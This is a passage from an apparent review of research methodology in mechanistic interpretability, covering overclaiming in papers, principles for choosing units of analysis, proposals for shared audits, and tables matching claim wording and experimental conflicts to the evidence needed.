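In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% used language that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Most of these were one level too high, as when a paper used patching and then described "the circuit". In 12.4% the gap was two levels, as when a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Gaps were just as common outside abstracts, so lack of space does not explain them.

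Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling, with some human oversight. Seven language models then repeated it from fixed instructions. Their agreement on the level of the claims was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the preset target of 0.6. When Opus repeated the task, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. The study ignored hedges, counting "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings were sound.

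The verb "encodes" shows why the labels were uncertain. The study's coding rules put it at the third level, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer researchers puts it at the first. Readers may understand it either way, so a paper that uses the word should define it.

### Principles and shared audits

A checklist suggests that a researcher can complete each item once and move on. Hu and colleagues instead offer five principles that researchers return to as they learn more:

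- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, head or circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Find out whether the network uses the information that it represents.
- Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
- Work out how the roles of different components fit together.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

They add that every step depends on how the researcher measures things. A single study may address only some of the principles, in any order.

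A later result can change which unit a researcher chooses to study. Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders in which individual features differed between separately trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Someone who began with single features could sensibly go back and study subspaces. But changing the unit could also be used to defend almost any claim, since a researcher whose prediction fails for one head can always say that the real mechanism lies at a higher level. The revised claim therefore needs its own prediction, tested on new data.

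Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the community to do more of the checking. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, they point to the dispute over matrices and cosets, which readers had no good way to settle until a third paper combined the two accounts. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which often remain in forum posts or private messages. The community would use this material to develop guidelines and keep revising them.

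Lan and colleagues also propose tools that trace each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it depends on. These tools could help find shared flaws by showing when several supporting studies used the same prompts or software. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and acknowledge that the platform would need active participation to be useful.

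### When an intervention effect is enough

All this testing takes time, and some uses of interpretability don't need a full account of a mechanism. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic view, in which researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge their methods by success on those tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the related point that the best way to divide a network into parts may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

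Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster, is the clearest case. An engineer who removes a head needs to know whether the model still performs well on the inputs it will receive. Self-repair helps the engineer, though it makes it harder to learn what the head did. Similarly, a probe that accurately detects dangerous requests can be a useful monitor even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Causal tracing did not reveal the best place to edit, but ROME could still insert new facts at almost any layer.

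The extra evidence can also take a lot of work to gather. To rule out every pair of heads, He and colleagues needed a huge number of interventions, which would be wasteful for someone who only wanted to find one pair that worked.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it holds under new conditions. They cite edits that failed when someone reworded the question, and probes that became unreliable on new kinds of data. In their view, identifying the right internal variables would help researchers predict these failures.

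Knowing part of a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Agarwal and colleagues could find where models chose a wrong sign, but in some cases could rarely flip it. Anyone who wants to use an intervention should therefore test it directly, under conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use. A fuller account of the mechanism becomes more valuable when such tests are impossible, for example when a monitor has to detect a rare behaviour with few examples.

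### Reading results that conflict

One failed test can outweigh three passed ones if the claim clearly predicted a pass, so researchers should not settle a conflict by counting the results on each side. Suppose a claim has passed the three independent tests in the earlier example, which puts its probability at 94%. If it fails a fourth test of the same kind, the probability falls to 80%. But if a true claim would pass the fourth test 99% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 17%.

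The last step in Wimsatt's account of robustness is to explain disagreements between lines of evidence. Many conflicts in interpretability arise because two experiments measured different things, and the pattern of disagreement can help researchers choose what to try next.

| Conflict | Possible explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a component restores the behaviour, but ablating it does no harm | Another component can do the same job, or the measure records only the final answer | Ablate suspected backups together, and measure logits |
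| Zero ablation does harm, but mean ablation does not | Later layers need a constant signal, or the average preserves the task signal | Take the average over ordinary text, and try resample ablation |
| A probe succeeds, but changing the direction it found has no effect | The model does not use the information, or uses it in another form | Try the same intervention on a variable that the model is known to use |
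| One direction has a large effect, but the whole state does not | The direction opens a dormant pathway, or other directions cancel its effect | Remove the part that later components cannot read |
| Two studies find different heads | The models, prompts or search methods differ | Run both methods on the same model and prompts |

A missing effect counts against a claim only if the experiment could have detected one. Eftekharizadeh checks this on a separate set of questions before relying on an attribution result. The measured effect must be large enough compared with its variation, and the leading components must stand out clearly from random ones.

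Some conflicts disappear when researchers state more precisely which property they tested, as Quirke did by separating necessity, decodability, repair and transfer.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The following table gives the least evidence that would justify some common kinds of wording.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "We can decode X from this head" | A probe that works on new data and beats a control with scrambled labels |
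| "This head affects the behaviour" | An intervention with a matched control |
| "This head matters mainly for this task" | The same intervention on other tasks of similar difficulty |
| "This head copies names" | A stated operation that predicts new results, and a test that its main rival would fail |
| "This head sends X to that head" | An intervention on the connection between them |
| "Only these heads do it" | A search for backups and alternative circuits |

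Someone writing up a result can then follow a short procedure:

1. Write down exactly what the experiment measured, including the model, the prompts and the type of intervention.
2. Find the strongest word in the claim, such as "copies", "stores", "only" or "the", and check what evidence it needs.
3. List the assumptions behind each result. Treat results that share a doubtful assumption as little more than one result.
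4. Name the most plausible rival explanation that remains, and say what result would favour it.
5. Run the missing test or choose a weaker word.

For example, the evidence that Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small are specific to copying was weak. It supports a heading such as "Five heads that affect a copying task". Calling them "copying heads" would require at least a clear difference between their effects on copying and on other tasks, and a test of whether they copy anything.
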